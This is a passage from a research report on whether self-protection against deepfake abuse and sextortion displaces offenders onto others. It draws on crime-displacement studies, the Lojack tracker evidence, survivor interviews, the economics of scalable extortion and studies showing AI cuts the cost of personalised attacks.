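CREST found only one study that pointed to target displacement. After a scheme in which residents marked their property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. The table has 26 cases because Guerette and Bowers counted individual observations, often several from one study, and included government reports as well as journal articles. CREST counted whole studies and included only peer-reviewed ones. Neither count provides much evidence about what happens when one teenager closes an account and a classmate does not.

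The evidence on changes of tactic is thin too, but some of it is encouraging. In Liverpool, residents and officials fitted more than 3,000 lockable gates to the alleys behind terraced houses. Burglars began to break in from the front more often, which is tactical displacement, but total burglary still fell substantially. In the mid-1990s, fraudsters in the United States copied the identity codes of mobile phones so that other people paid for their calls. This fraud cost up to $800 million a year until phone companies changed their systems and all but stopped it. The next most common fraud, opening an account with false identity papers, did not grow to replace it. Supporters of model refusal hope for roughly the same result, but no AI company controls the open-weight models in the way that phone companies controlled the networks every fraudster had to use.

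The port of Rotterdam is a less encouraging case. Better security there led cocaine traffickers to rely on bribed port employees, who lent out access cards or helped shipments past the checks. CREST classes this as a change of offender, because it involved people who had not taken part before.

The reasons criminologists give for limited displacement are also somewhat weaker online, where an extortionist can open another profile without the obstacles offenders face when they move to a new place. The European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced* (2022) stresses that moving is hard work. A burglar whose neighbourhood fits new locks has to find transport and get to know unfamiliar streets, and many burglars are not determined enough to bother. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that drug dealers who try to move may run into rivals defending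 their territory.

Some obstacles do carry over. Extortionists are still short of time and have to collect the money, and a person who has used one simple app may not know how to run an open-weight model. The theory therefore predicts less displacement when offenders must learn something new to get around a measure than when the skills they have are enough. A refusal should prevent more abuse if the only remaining tools are technically demanding than if a dozen easy websites remain. This prediction is reasonable, but the street studies did not test it.

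Displaced abuse is also harder to find online. The criminologist Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, argued that even total displacement could go unnoticed if offenders scattered across enough places and types of crime. If 100 blocked burglaries all reappeared, spread evenly over 20 districts with 500 offences a year each, every district would see five more, a 1% rise that ordinary yearly variation would hide. It would also hide a benefit spread that widely. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that the reviews may undercount displacement for this reason, and lists internet fraud among the hard-to-detect crimes offenders might switch to. Extortionists can scatter their victims over several countries and platforms, so finding no displacement should be less reassuring online than on a housing estate.

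### Situational prevention of cybercrime

Direct evidence from the internet would be better than any analogy with burglary, but there is little of it. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) describes two fields that had worked largely apart. Computer security specialists had designed defences from the start but concentrated on the technology, while criminologists who study opportunities for crime had been slow to take an interest in cybercrime. This division matters because an engineer can test whether a defence stops an attack without checking whether the attacker then tries someone else.

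Brewer, de Vel-Palumbo, Hutchings and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, reviewed the evidence on measures such as security software, surveillance and warning messages. They call these by far the most common way of trying to prevent cybercrime, but concluded that it was still unclear whether they work. They excluded laboratory tests of security products, arguing that such tests ignore how people and organisations behave in practice. The same objection would apply to judging model refusal only by the share of test prompts that a model declines.

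More recent work has looked more widely but has not settled the question. Moneva and Schiks, in *What works in situational cybercrime prevention*, say that situational crime prevention has succeeded against other crimes for decades, often with support from experiments, and that this record inspired researchers to try it online. *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, which describes an Australian research project, gives a practical reason why progress is hard to judge. Organisations choose their security controls from technical standards that do not link each control to a way of preventing crime, so it is difficult to tell whether a given control reduces criminal opportunities at all.

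*Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2023) reviewed 352 articles from computer science and criminology. Criminologists recognise 25 situational techniques, but most of the research used only a few of them and rarely explained how a measure would reduce the opportunity for a particular crime. Without that explanation, Cornish and Clarke's theory is hard to apply. For example, an evaluator who has not worked out how limiting messages from strangers hinders an extortionist will not know which substitutes to look for.

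## The view that hardening burdens victims and should not be the main defence

Economists and criminologists mostly ask how much crime a precaution prevents and how much it moves elsewhere. People who work with survivors of image-based abuse also ask how the precaution burdens the person who has to take it. A dancer who closes her public profile may avoid having a fake nude made of her, but she may also lose bookings, which a count of attacks would leave out.

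Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, write that locked profiles may reduce exposure but also limit women's "visibility, voice, and participation". They accept that privacy settings give someone under attack immediate control, but they object to treating those settings as the main solution because the daily work of staying safe then falls on the people whom offenders target. Google funded their fieldwork and employs Zarzycka, and it has an interest in how much the law requires of platforms.

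The criticism applies mainly to privacy lockdown and to platform tools that act only after a victim files a report. It mostly does not apply to model refusal, which requires no action from the person in the photo.

### Withdrawal from online life

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) has some of the most direct figures on how fear of deepfakes changes behaviour. In a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 67% were at least somewhat worried that someone would put them in a sexual deepfake (71% of girls and 62% of boys). The worried teenagers then reported what they had changed online as a result. The right-hand column below converts their answers into shares of all teenagers.

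| Change made because of the worry | Worried teenagers | All teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| More careful about what they post | 38% | 26% |
| Made accounts private | 30% | 20% |
| Post pictures of themselves less often | 23% | 15% |
| Stopped posting pictures of themselves | 14% | 9% |
| Deleted some or all accounts | 9% | 6% |

These steps differ greatly in how much they make a girl give up. If she makes her account private, she can still show pictures to her friends, but if she deletes it, she may lose touch with people she knew only there. A count of victims would not show this difference between two girls who were never attacked.

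Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 641 women in public life from 119 countries in late 2025 for *Tipping point*. Because of online abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work. Half of the writers and other public communicators censored themselves on social media, as did 45% of the journalists, up from 30% in a similar survey in 2020. One journalist and community organiser had resigned from her job in December 2023 and was living on rice porridge.

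These women were responding to online violence of every kind, including threats and hate speech. Only 6% had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images, so we cannot tell from the survey how much of the self-censorship is due to AI. People also post less for reasons unrelated to abuse. Le Conte reports in *It's official AI hates women* that the share of British adults who actively post on social media fell from 61% to 49% in a year, and thinks the move to short videos may explain some of the fall.

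Interviews show more of what withdrawal involves. Arora and colleagues interviewed twelve people in Mexico in 2025, including two survivors of deepfakes and four survivors of abuse involving real pictures. One survivor spent a year off social media except to publicise her case, and would no longer post photos of her baby. Another checks who has viewed her posts and blocks any profile she doesn't recognise, about 200 so far. Both had already suffered abuse, so their withdrawal is partly harm from that abuse and partly a precaution against more. Only the precaution is a burden of hardening, and the interviews don't show how much of the withdrawal it accounts for.

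### What reporting asks of survivors

Platforms often remove an abusive image only after the victim asks them to. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had tried to get intimate pictures of themselves removed. Five had been minors when the abuse happened. The researchers recruited participants through Instagram adverts, university mailing lists, social media accounts that survivors follow and an advocacy organisation. The interviews, held between April and August 2025, lasted 106 minutes on average, with a trauma-trained consultant present.

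The researchers analysed the transcripts using a standard questionnaire on "institutional betrayal", meaning the further harm an organisation does when it responds badly to someone who depends on it. Nearly all of its twelve items matched something participants described. One person had to find their own stolen photos on abusive websites, take screenshots and send them to Google. The websites then put the photos back, and the person filled in the form four to six times, about every two or three days. Another participant's picture stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, by which time other people had copied it widely. A third participant's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and several lawsuits to learn from Instagram who was sending out her client's photos.

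Self-protection sometimes made reporting harder. A girl who had repeatedly blocked and unblocked the man threatening her on Reddit could no longer report him there. On Discord, deleting his messages also deleted the evidence she needed. When she reported an offender on Discord, volunteer moderators banned her for several days for "teen self-endangerment". Afterwards, she told Reddit only part of the story because she feared another ban.

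Thirteen interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Qiwei and colleagues sought many people who had dealt with several platforms, whose cases may be harder than usual. They also left out anyone who gave up before starting a report, so they may have missed some of the worst obstacles. Most of the cases they quote involve real photos, though a victim of a fake would have to use much the same forms. The interviews also took place before May 2026, when the law began requiring American platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

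Harlan, Jo and Crockett reached a similar view in *Mapping the Burden* by working through the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, rather than relying on survivors' memories. They found the systems unclear and onerous. Most of the companies leave a reported picture visible while they decide what to do. Harlan and colleagues also criticise systems that hide the picture only from the person who reported it.

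### Who is able to hide

Some people cannot hide without losing their livelihood. Sex workers use photos to find clients, and for many of them working online is the safest option because they can vet clients first. All the workers interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* had lost income since they began to fear advertising in their usual channels. These interviews, conducted by a reporter who also works for a sex workers' rights alliance, are weak evidence of how widespread the losses are. Still, it is clear why hiding would reduce their income, and the same reason applies to performers, politicians and journalists, whose work also depends on being visible.

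Being careful does not always protect people. Kelly, a refugee in Turkey, made sure that the photos in their adverts for sex work gave no hint of who they were. A colleague who already knew about the work sent them fake nudes and threatened to report them to the authorities.

Other people lack time or knowledge. Going back through years of old posts on several platforms takes hours, and getting an image removed can require some legal knowledge. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that X took down AI-generated nudes far faster in response to copyright complaints than to reports under its own nudity policy. Victims have to know this to benefit, and Qiwei and colleagues warn that a copyright complaint can reveal the complainant's identity to the abuser. They also found that platforms responded much better to lawyers, whom most of their participants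 could not afford. Sex workers face an additional risk because most platforms ask for identifying details before removing anything.

The groups with the least freedom to hide may also face the most abuse. Incogni, a company that sells privacy services, and the National Organization for Women surveyed 10,000 American women in January 2026. SecurityBrief US's *Survey finds sharp rise in online abuse of US women* (2026) reports that 27% of all respondents and 55% of LGBTQ+ women had experienced online abuse. Rates were also markedly higher among women in highly visible jobs, according to Incogni's *Survey*. A public job both attracts abuse and makes hiding hard because strangers need to be able to find the person.

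The survey did not measure how well these women protected themselves, so it does not show that exposed people are unprotected. Many are probably trying hard to protect themselves. Felicity Oswald, chief executive of the British youth organisation Girlguiding, reports that 92% of girls and young women aged 7 to 21 had taken at least one step to be safer online, and that 77% had experienced an online harm in the past year.

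Mikos argues that displaced crime tends to fall on people whom it hurts less, because those with the most to lose take the most precautions. Unequal ability to hide weakens this argument too. Sex workers do not fit the pattern. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, had to move house after an ex-girlfriend sent fake nudes to their family and the pictures spread online, because the original photos gave away the address. Someone in that position has good reason to hide but may be unable to afford it. If extortionists respond to closed profiles by targeting people who must stay visible, the displaced cases could do more harm than the ones prevented. This worry applies less to harassers, who often target one particular person.

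### Duties on companies and offenders

People who hold this view want to shift the burden from victims to those who make, spread or profit from abusive images. Several survivors who spoke to Qiwei and colleagues wanted platforms to search for these images themselves and to ban offenders instead of only deleting their posts. One argued that platforms should take down reported images immediately and review them afterwards. Others wanted a trained person to handle the reports for them.

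Harlan and colleagues would extend responsibility to the businesses that nudify tools rely on, including app stores, search engines, payment processors and cloud hosts. They also want American law to punish people for creating nudified images as well as distributing them, as Britain, South Korea and Australia do. Nation.Cymru's *More than 40% of girls in Wales asked for nude photos online* reports that the children's charity Barnardo's wants the British government to make the regulator's guidance on violence against women and girls a mandatory code for platforms.

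Such duties can displace abuse too, since the customers of a nudify site that loses its payment company may find another site, but the duties don't require the person in the photo to give anything up.

Duties on companies can still harm the people they are meant to help. After a 2018 American law made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking, Tumblr removed all nude content. This took down pictures that one survivor had spent years trying to get removed, but also pictures that sex workers and others had chosen to share. Sharing such images by choice had been part of that survivor's recovery. Activists in Mexico told Arora and colleagues that their posts reached fewer people when the posts contained words related to sex or violence.

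### Protection now, and the question of blame

Defenders of hardening reply that a teenager needs protection now, while a new law or a prosecution may take years. In Mexico City, authorities opened 3,205 investigations into digital sexual violence between 2020 and 2024, and about 95% never reached a court. Advocates cite this as proof that the state must do better, but it is also a good reason to tell people about privacy settings in the meantime. In *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Fowler quotes Debby Herbenick, who studies adolescent sexual behaviour at Indiana University. Herbenick does not want anyone to live in fear online, but thinks that in an unsafe space it is "self-protective to take some steps".

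Many critics of hardening accept this. In *The Girls are Online*, the Family Online Safety Institute calls it unacceptable that the safest option for women and girls is to limit or leave their online lives, but it also recommends better blocking tools and stronger default privacy settings for teenagers. Few people on either side would take such tools away, so the practical disagreement is about how much to rely on them.

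Advising people to protect themselves does not have to imply blaming them if they are attacked, though in practice people often go from one to the other. Arora and colleagues expect fakes to weaken victim-blaming somewhat, because the victim need never have taken an intimate photo. But friends of Julie, a Brazilian journalist whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed about fake nudes of her, asked what she had expected after posting pictures of herself online. They blamed her for posting ordinary photos instead of for taking nude ones. As private accounts become more common, people may find it easier to blame anyone who has a public one.

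It also matters who gives the advice. When one Mexican survivor went to the public prosecutor's office, officials first told her not to post pictures of her body. A friend might say the same out of concern, but the prosecutor's job was to pursue the offender.

Blame also makes victims less likely to seek help. In the Common Sense Media survey, 53% of teenagers said they would be more likely to tell a trusted adult about AI-generated sexual content if they knew the adult would not blame them. A teenager who is afraid to tell anyone is easier to extort, so a warning that sounds like an accusation could undo some of the protection it was meant to give. Automatic privacy settings avoid much of this problem because the child does not have to do anything and cannot be accused of forgetting.

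### Which costs enter the total

In the earlier example of a school, 100 pupils go private and so prevent five cases a year among themselves. If none of those cases moves to other pupils, the change is worthwhile as long as the burden on the average pupil is less than a twentieth of the harm done in an average case. If two cases reappear elsewhere, the limit drops to about a thirty-third. If all five reappear and do as much harm as before, even a trivial burden leaves the pupils as a group worse off.

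For most pupils, a private account probably costs much less than either limit. For 100 performers who find work through public profiles, the cost could well be higher, and hardening would then cost more than it saved even if it displaced no abuse. Shavell's model includes such costs by adding each household's spending on precautions to its expected loss. Total victimisation includes only the harm that offenders do, so even a perfect measurement of it would omit the income that a sex worker loses by not advertising.

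Surveys could in principle measure these burdens, but they cannot settle who ought to bear them, and many advocates care about that as well as the total. Suppose a platform could prevent some abuse by spending $1,000 on better detection, or its users could prevent the same amount with $900 worth of their time. Someone who cares only about the total would leave the work to the users. Qiwei and colleagues, who regard platforms as institutions with duties to the people who depend on them, would presumably want the platform to pay.

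## Can offenders see who is protected?

A protected household can make its neighbours safer or less safe, depending on whether burglars can tell it is protected. Bars on a window send burglars next door, while hidden safes make burglary less rewarding across the whole street. But hidden safes protect neighbours only if burglars learn how common they are, which Shavell assumes happens through long experience.

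Owners have a reason to show their protection, since burglars can only avoid a safe they know about. The model in *Hide or Show?* (2018) lets owners choose whether thieves can see their defences, and it always has a stable outcome in which the defences are visible.

Car theft in the United States and Mexico comes close to a natural experiment. Drivers in both countries had the same tracking device, but only thieves in Mexico could tell which cars were likely to carry it.

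### A tracker that any car might carry

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that American police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with Lojack and $4,000 without it.

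Thieves could not tell which cars had a Lojack transmitter, so buying one did not make a car less likely to be stolen, and any fall in theft benefited car owners in general. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by Ayres and Levitt, found that theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and less in the rest of the state. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after Lojack arrived, but those figures include the effect of anything else that changed in the same years. Ayres and Levitt estimate that Lojack itself prevented one theft a year for every three transmitters installed in a central city. Rates of other crimes barely changed, which makes it less likely that thieves had switched to other crimes or that car theft was following a general fall in crime.

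A few transmitters can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If 2% of cars carry one, somebody who steals a single car will probably not take a car that the police can follow. Somebody who steals 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and somebody who steals 100 has an 87% chance. The police may then find the thief's workshop as well as the car. NBER reports that Lojack led to the break-up of 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts in Los Angeles alone.

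Buyers received less than 10% of a transmitter's social benefit, so most drivers had little reason to pay for one, especially if they had theft insurance. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an additional transmitter was as much as 15 times its social cost.

### The same tracker in cars that thieves could recognise

In Mexico, Ford made an exclusive deal with the company that sold Lojack. It fitted the device free of charge in selected new models in four states, which include Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised the fact in the local media. The transmitter was still hidden inside the car, but everybody could find out which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated how thefts changed for four groups of cars:

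| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, four Lojack states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Same models, other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models, four Lojack states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48%. In the other states, where the same models had no tracker, thieves took about 22 more of them a year. Counting only these two changes, there were 97 fewer thefts a year overall, and about 18% of the thefts avoided among protected cars had moved to the other states. Visible protection did harm other owners, as the economists predicted, but it prevented more thefts than it displaced.

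The net figure is less certain than the 48%. The best estimate is that thefts of other models in the four states fell, but the estimates are so imprecise that those thefts could have risen by about 160 a year, which would more than cancel the gain of 97.

Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, using thefts reported to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004 and allowing for separate trends in each state. The usual method, comparing states that had the scheme with those that did not, would make the device look more effective than it was if thieves moved to the comparison states and raised thefts there. With Gonzalez-Navarro's approach, some other change at the same time could look like an effect of Lojack. However, thefts of these models had been fairly steady beforehand, and Ford executives said that they had introduced the device to sell more cars, not in response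 to theft. The geography also suggests displacement, since the risk for the unprotected Ford models rose by 156% in the nearest states, with no clear change farther away.

The data cover only insured cars, and they record where a dealer sold each car, not where its owner kept it. They also cannot rule out that thieves moved to other crimes. Convictions for theft of all kinds rose by around 10% in the Lojack states, which could be due to chance, better detection of car thieves, or thieves switching to stealing other things.

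After the first year, the scheme came closer to hidden protection. Ford paid for the first year of the tracking service, but owners then had to pay about $100 a year to keep it, and only 60% did. A thief looking at a two-year-old car could not tell whether its owner had renewed. The scheme reduced the risk of theft by 51% in the first year and 44% in the second, so owners who let the service lapse probably kept much of the benefit. Gonzalez-Navarro acknowledges that thieves may not have known that the service could lapse. In that case, these owners benefited because thieves wrongly believed their cars were still tracked, just as the bus company benefited from a mistaken belief about its dummy cameras.

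The two countries also differed in ways other than visibility. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico took place at gunpoint, and Ford fitted the tracker to every new car of the chosen models, whereas few American drivers had one. Much of the Mexican demand also seems to have been for parts that fit a particular model, which would explain why thieves looked for the same Fords in other states instead of taking other cars nearby. The comparison supports the theory about visibility but does not measure how much visibility alone contributed.

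### When protection stays the same and becomes visible

*Guns, Privacy, and Crime* (Acquisti and Tucker, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of visibility. In December 2008 a Memphis newspaper published a searchable list with the names and postcodes of people in Tennessee who had permits to carry a handgun. Hardly anyone looked at it until February 2009, when gun owners' groups campaigned against it and it received nearly 590,000 page views in a month. Burglars could now find out where permit holders lived, although the campaign had not armed anybody.

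Burglaries then fell by 18% in the areas with the most permits and rose in areas with few, both relative to areas with a middling number. Burglaries did not change comparably in neighbouring counties outside Tennessee, which the list did not cover. The National Rifle Association had long argued that concealed guns protect unarmed people too, because criminals cannot tell who has one. The burglars' apparent response to the list fits that argument. But these changes are relative, so we can't tell from them whether Memphis as a whole had more burglaries or fewer.

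### What an extortionist can see

Financial extortionists usually choose whom to approach. Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, analysed 23,705 anonymous reports from victims to a support site called Scam Survivors. Of the 4,427 who answered a question about who made contact first, 81% said the offender did. It is therefore important what offenders can see about a person before they write.

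The predictions in this table are inferences from the research on theft, not findings about online abuse.

| Protection | When the offender finds out | Predicted effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Private profile | Before writing | More risk, because the offender can skip it |
| Unannounced platform detection | Perhaps never | Less risk, because the offender wastes time |
| Readiness to report | After making the threat | Less risk, if reports cost the offender much |
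| Refusal to pay | After making the threat | Less risk, if refusal is common enough to notice |
| Image-matching register | When an upload fails | Little change in extortion; harassers may try another site |

A private profile is even easier to recognise than a Ford with a tracker. If an extortionist takes ten seconds to check a profile and half the profiles are private, finding a public one takes 20 seconds on average, which is hardly a deterrent. But the extortionist may spend an hour talking to someone who refuses to pay, and can't tell from the profile who will refuse.

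Platforms can sometimes choose how visible to make an obstacle. Instagram, for example, either blocks a suspicious follow request or sends it to a spam folder. Extortionists whose requests are blocked know to try another person or open a new account, but if a request goes to spam, they see only that the teenager hasn't answered, which could also mean the teenager isn't interested. On this reasoning, the spam folder should displace less abuse, at least until offenders notice a suspiciously low response rate. It would also make sense for platforms to announce that they filter some requests without revealing which ones. Police decoy sites similarly make offenders unsure which abuse services are real.

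Readiness to report is the closest equivalent to Lojack, since the offender discovers it too late and may suffer for it. But Lojack led police to the thief, whereas a report of sextortion may only close an account that the offender can replace. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, examined reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the national reporting line. The centre received an average of 812 reports of sextortion a week in the year to August 2023. Of the reports linked to a country, 47% were linked to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire. Offenders evidently continued despite this reporting, although there might have been more of them without it.

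An image-matching register protects its user if the offender tries to post the picture on a participating site. It is less likely to discourage extortionists, who make their money from the threat and may never try to post anything. A register would reduce their income only if victims who had used it felt safe enough to refuse to pay.

### Does refusing to pay deter extortionists?

Refusing to pay is like keeping jewellery in a safe, because it lowers the offender's return but the offender can't see it in advance. Refusals protect other people only if extortionists learn that refusals are common. They should learn this faster than burglars learn about safes, because they find out how every threat ends. An extortionist who threatens ten people a week and receives $100 from each of four earns $400. If only two pay, the income falls to $200, and the extortionist will notice within weeks. News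 of poor returns may also spread among offenders, since they appear to share methods. Thorn found the same threats, word for word, in reports about different victims, and Edwards and Hollely describe the tactics as "remarkably standardised".

Extortionists' response to falling income is harder to predict. In Shavell's model, thieves steal less when each house yields less, but an extortionist with spare hours and few other ways to earn money might instead write to more people or threaten each one more brutally. If so, getting better at refusing would protect the people who refuse but leave others facing more attempts.

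Evidence on how often victims pay is poor. In Thorn's analysis, only 8.9% of reports described any effect on the victim. Of those, 38% mentioned a payment, or about 3% of all reports. Neither 38% nor 3% is a good estimate of how many victims pay, because a platform may file a report without knowing how the case ended, and people who lost money may be more likely to describe what happened. The figures also don't cover change over time, so they can't be used to tell whether offenders respond when more victims refuse to pay.

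Offenders often settle for less than they ask. The median payment in the reports was $100, while the median demand was $390, taking the largest sum mentioned in each case. Some offenders in Edwards and Hollely's data named no figure and asked for whatever the victim could afford. An extortionist who will accept any amount can tolerate many refusals if each attempt takes little time.

Paying often fails to end the threats. Among victims in Thorn's data who mentioned a payment, 27% described further demands. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Thousands of boys, young men falling prey to financial sextortion crimes* draws on more than 6,500 accounts from an online support forum. It concludes that giving in generally leads to frequent new demands, and 93% of the posts that discussed payment described more demands afterwards. The forum figure is probably higher in part because people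 whose extortionist went away after one payment have less reason to ask for help there. But a report filed soon after the first payment won't include any demands that come later.

Less is known about what happens to victims who refuse. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, about a quarter of whom had experienced sextortion as minors. Among those victims, 17% knew that the offender had carried out a threat, including 33% of those who knew the offender offline and 8% of those who knew the offender only online. In the earlier hotline data, 1,837 reports named a platform where the offender had threatened to post the pictures, and 102 of those reports confirmed that the offender had shared the pictures. These are all minimum figures, since a victim may not know that a picture is circulating.

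None of them separates people who refused from people who paid, and the survey covers every kind of demand, including many for more pictures or a relationship. Even a direct comparison could mislead, because victims facing the most credible threats may be the most likely to pay. Still, a stranger who wants money has little to gain from releasing a picture, because doing so ends their leverage over that victim and the next victim is unlikely to hear about it.

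If that is right, refusing to pay leaves the individual better off than buying a Lojack did. A driver paid for a device that mostly benefited other people, while a victim who refuses keeps the money and may avoid further demands. Refusing is hard when frightened, but easier for a teenager who has already heard that strangers seldom carry out such threats. If a school teaches this to half of its pupils, an extortionist cannot tell from their profiles which half, and may give up on the school after several unsuccessful conversations. If the trained pupils announced on their profiles that they would never pay, the extortionist would know to write to the others.

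## Does the offender want one person, or anyone who will pay?

Extortionists whose targets at a school refuse to pay can write to other pupils, because anyone's money will do. Changing targets is usually easier for them than changing tactics, since the same messages will work on the next open profile. A man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend is unlikely to switch to a stranger if she closes her account, but he may well change tactics, for instance by using pictures he already has, opening a new account or asking a mutual friend to show him her posts.

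Men and women tend to face different kinds of offender. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, gives this breakdown for clients of a British helpline that supports adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share:

| Offender | Female clients | Male clients |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former partner | 53.2% | 8.8% |
| Another known person | 12% | 8.3% |
| Unknown person | 9.6% | 3.9% |
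| Criminal gang | 6.7% | 79% |

These categories cover only about 82% of the offenders against women. Even so, women knew roughly two-thirds of the offenders against them, while nearly four in five offenders against men were gangs. Men made up 94% of the clients who sought help with financial sextortion, and women appeared in 98.9% of the pictures that the helpline asked websites to remove.

A private account mainly keeps out strangers, so it protects better against the abuse that men report than against the abuse that women report. The worry about target displacement also applies mostly to the abuse of men. However, these reports come from adults who asked for help, and most of their cases involve real pictures. In 2025 the helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images being shared, and Mortimer thinks many victims never find out that such images exist.

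People who make fakes may also be less fixed on one victim than people who share real pictures. Mortimer lists sexual gratification, approval from peers and the wish to create the "best" content among their motives. A boy who wants to impress his friends with a fake nude could choose any of several girls in his class, so he may know his victim and still switch to another girl if the first has no photos online. The X users who replied to women's photos by asking Grok to undress the women may have cared just as little which woman they targeted.

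Extortionists can change in the opposite direction, from accepting any victim to pursuing one. *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), an analysis of victims' reports, found repeated demands for payment in 48.9% of sextortion cases and a move to another channel in 46.7%. A victim who has paid once is a better prospect than a stranger, so an extortionist who is blocked at that stage seems more likely to send a message from a new account than to look for a new victim.

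### What a contact is worth

An offender who will take anyone has to decide how many people to approach and how much effort to spend on each. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the average gain from an attack, including failed attempts, has to exceed the average cost. Spam meets this condition because it is what Herley calls scalable: sending twice as many messages costs hardly any more. An attack that needs research or conversation for each target is not scalable, because doubling the targets doubles the work.

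Suppose 0.5% of the people an extortionist contacts pay $400. Each contact then brings in $2 on average. If it costs $3 to study a profile, make a convincing fake and write a personal threat, the extortionist loses $1 per contact and has no reason to start. If AI reduces the cost to $0.20, the extortionist makes $1.80 per contact. The table shows what happens if hardening then halves the share of people who pay.

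| Cost of one contact | Profit before hardening | Profit after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $0.20 | $1.80 | $0.80 |

Of the three contact costs, hardening makes extortion unprofitable only at $1.50. At $3 it was already unprofitable, and at $0.20 it still makes a good profit. The result depends on the size of the payment. At $100, the median payment in the reports that Thorn analysed, a $0.20 contact would earn $0.30 before hardening and only $0.05 afterwards.

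Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives a general rule. Attacking everybody is profitable if:

d > C / (G + C)

d is the share of people who would pay, C is the cost of each attempt, and G is the net gain from a success. In the example, G + C is $400. At $3 a contact, more than 0.75% of people would have to pay for the offender to profit. At $0.20, the offender breaks even if one person in 2,000 pays, so hardening would have to stop nine in ten of the original payers before contacting everybody became unprofitable. If attempts cost nothing, one payer makes any number of them profitable.

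An attacker who cannot afford to approach everybody has to guess who will pay, and will sometimes guess wrong. Herley works through a case in which one person in ten is a profitable target and a success earns nine times the cost of an attempt. The attacker ranks people by how promising they look, and ranks a profitable person above an unprofitable one 90% of the time. The best strategy is then to attack about 82% of the profitable people and 18% of the rest, or about a quarter of the population.

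As profitable targets become rarer, attackers waste more effort on people who yield nothing. They have to concentrate on the surest prospects and leave most other people alone, including most of those who would have paid. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in the share of profitable targets can reduce the number of victims by a factor of a thousand. This is a mathematical version of what Clarke and Weisburd call discouragement. It is one of the strongest theoretical arguments for hardening, but the effect disappears as the cost of an attempt approaches zero.

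The scammers Herley describes reduce wasted effort in another way. They tell stories about African riches so far-fetched that only unusually trusting people reply, which saves the scammers from long conversations with people who would eventually catch on. An extortionist can likewise send a threat to many people and wait to see who panics. These offenders have less need for profile information to predict who will pay.

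The cost of attacking each person used to protect almost everybody, including people who took no precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This would occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who put work into each target need targets worth much more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so these attackers ignore nearly everyone.

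Sextortion fits that last argument badly. The extortionist needs someone who is frightened and can find $100, and such people are common.

### How far AI has cut the cost

Herley classed personalised phishing, in which a scammer writes a message using facts about the recipient, as non-scalable because each message took research. This is no longer true. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that AI models could write such a message from public social media data for between $0.002 and $0.004, and for under a cent even with the most expensive model and settings.

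Personalised messages also work better than generic ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a test of a system that researched people and wrote to them automatically. Its messages got 54% of recipients to click on a link, about the same as messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that such a system takes about 260 hours to build and becomes more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, which is about three minutes of building time per person. These tests show how little work it now takes to tailor messages, but they don't show how many people would pay a blackmailer, which is much harder than clicking on a link.

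AI can also look for material to use in a threat. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that, until recently, an attacker could reach many people with a generic attack or study a few people closely, but not both. They gave a language model the emails of 150 employees of the energy company Enron and asked it to describe everyone each employee wrote to. Without further help, it correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, having inferred from messages about groceries and errands that another woman was his wife.

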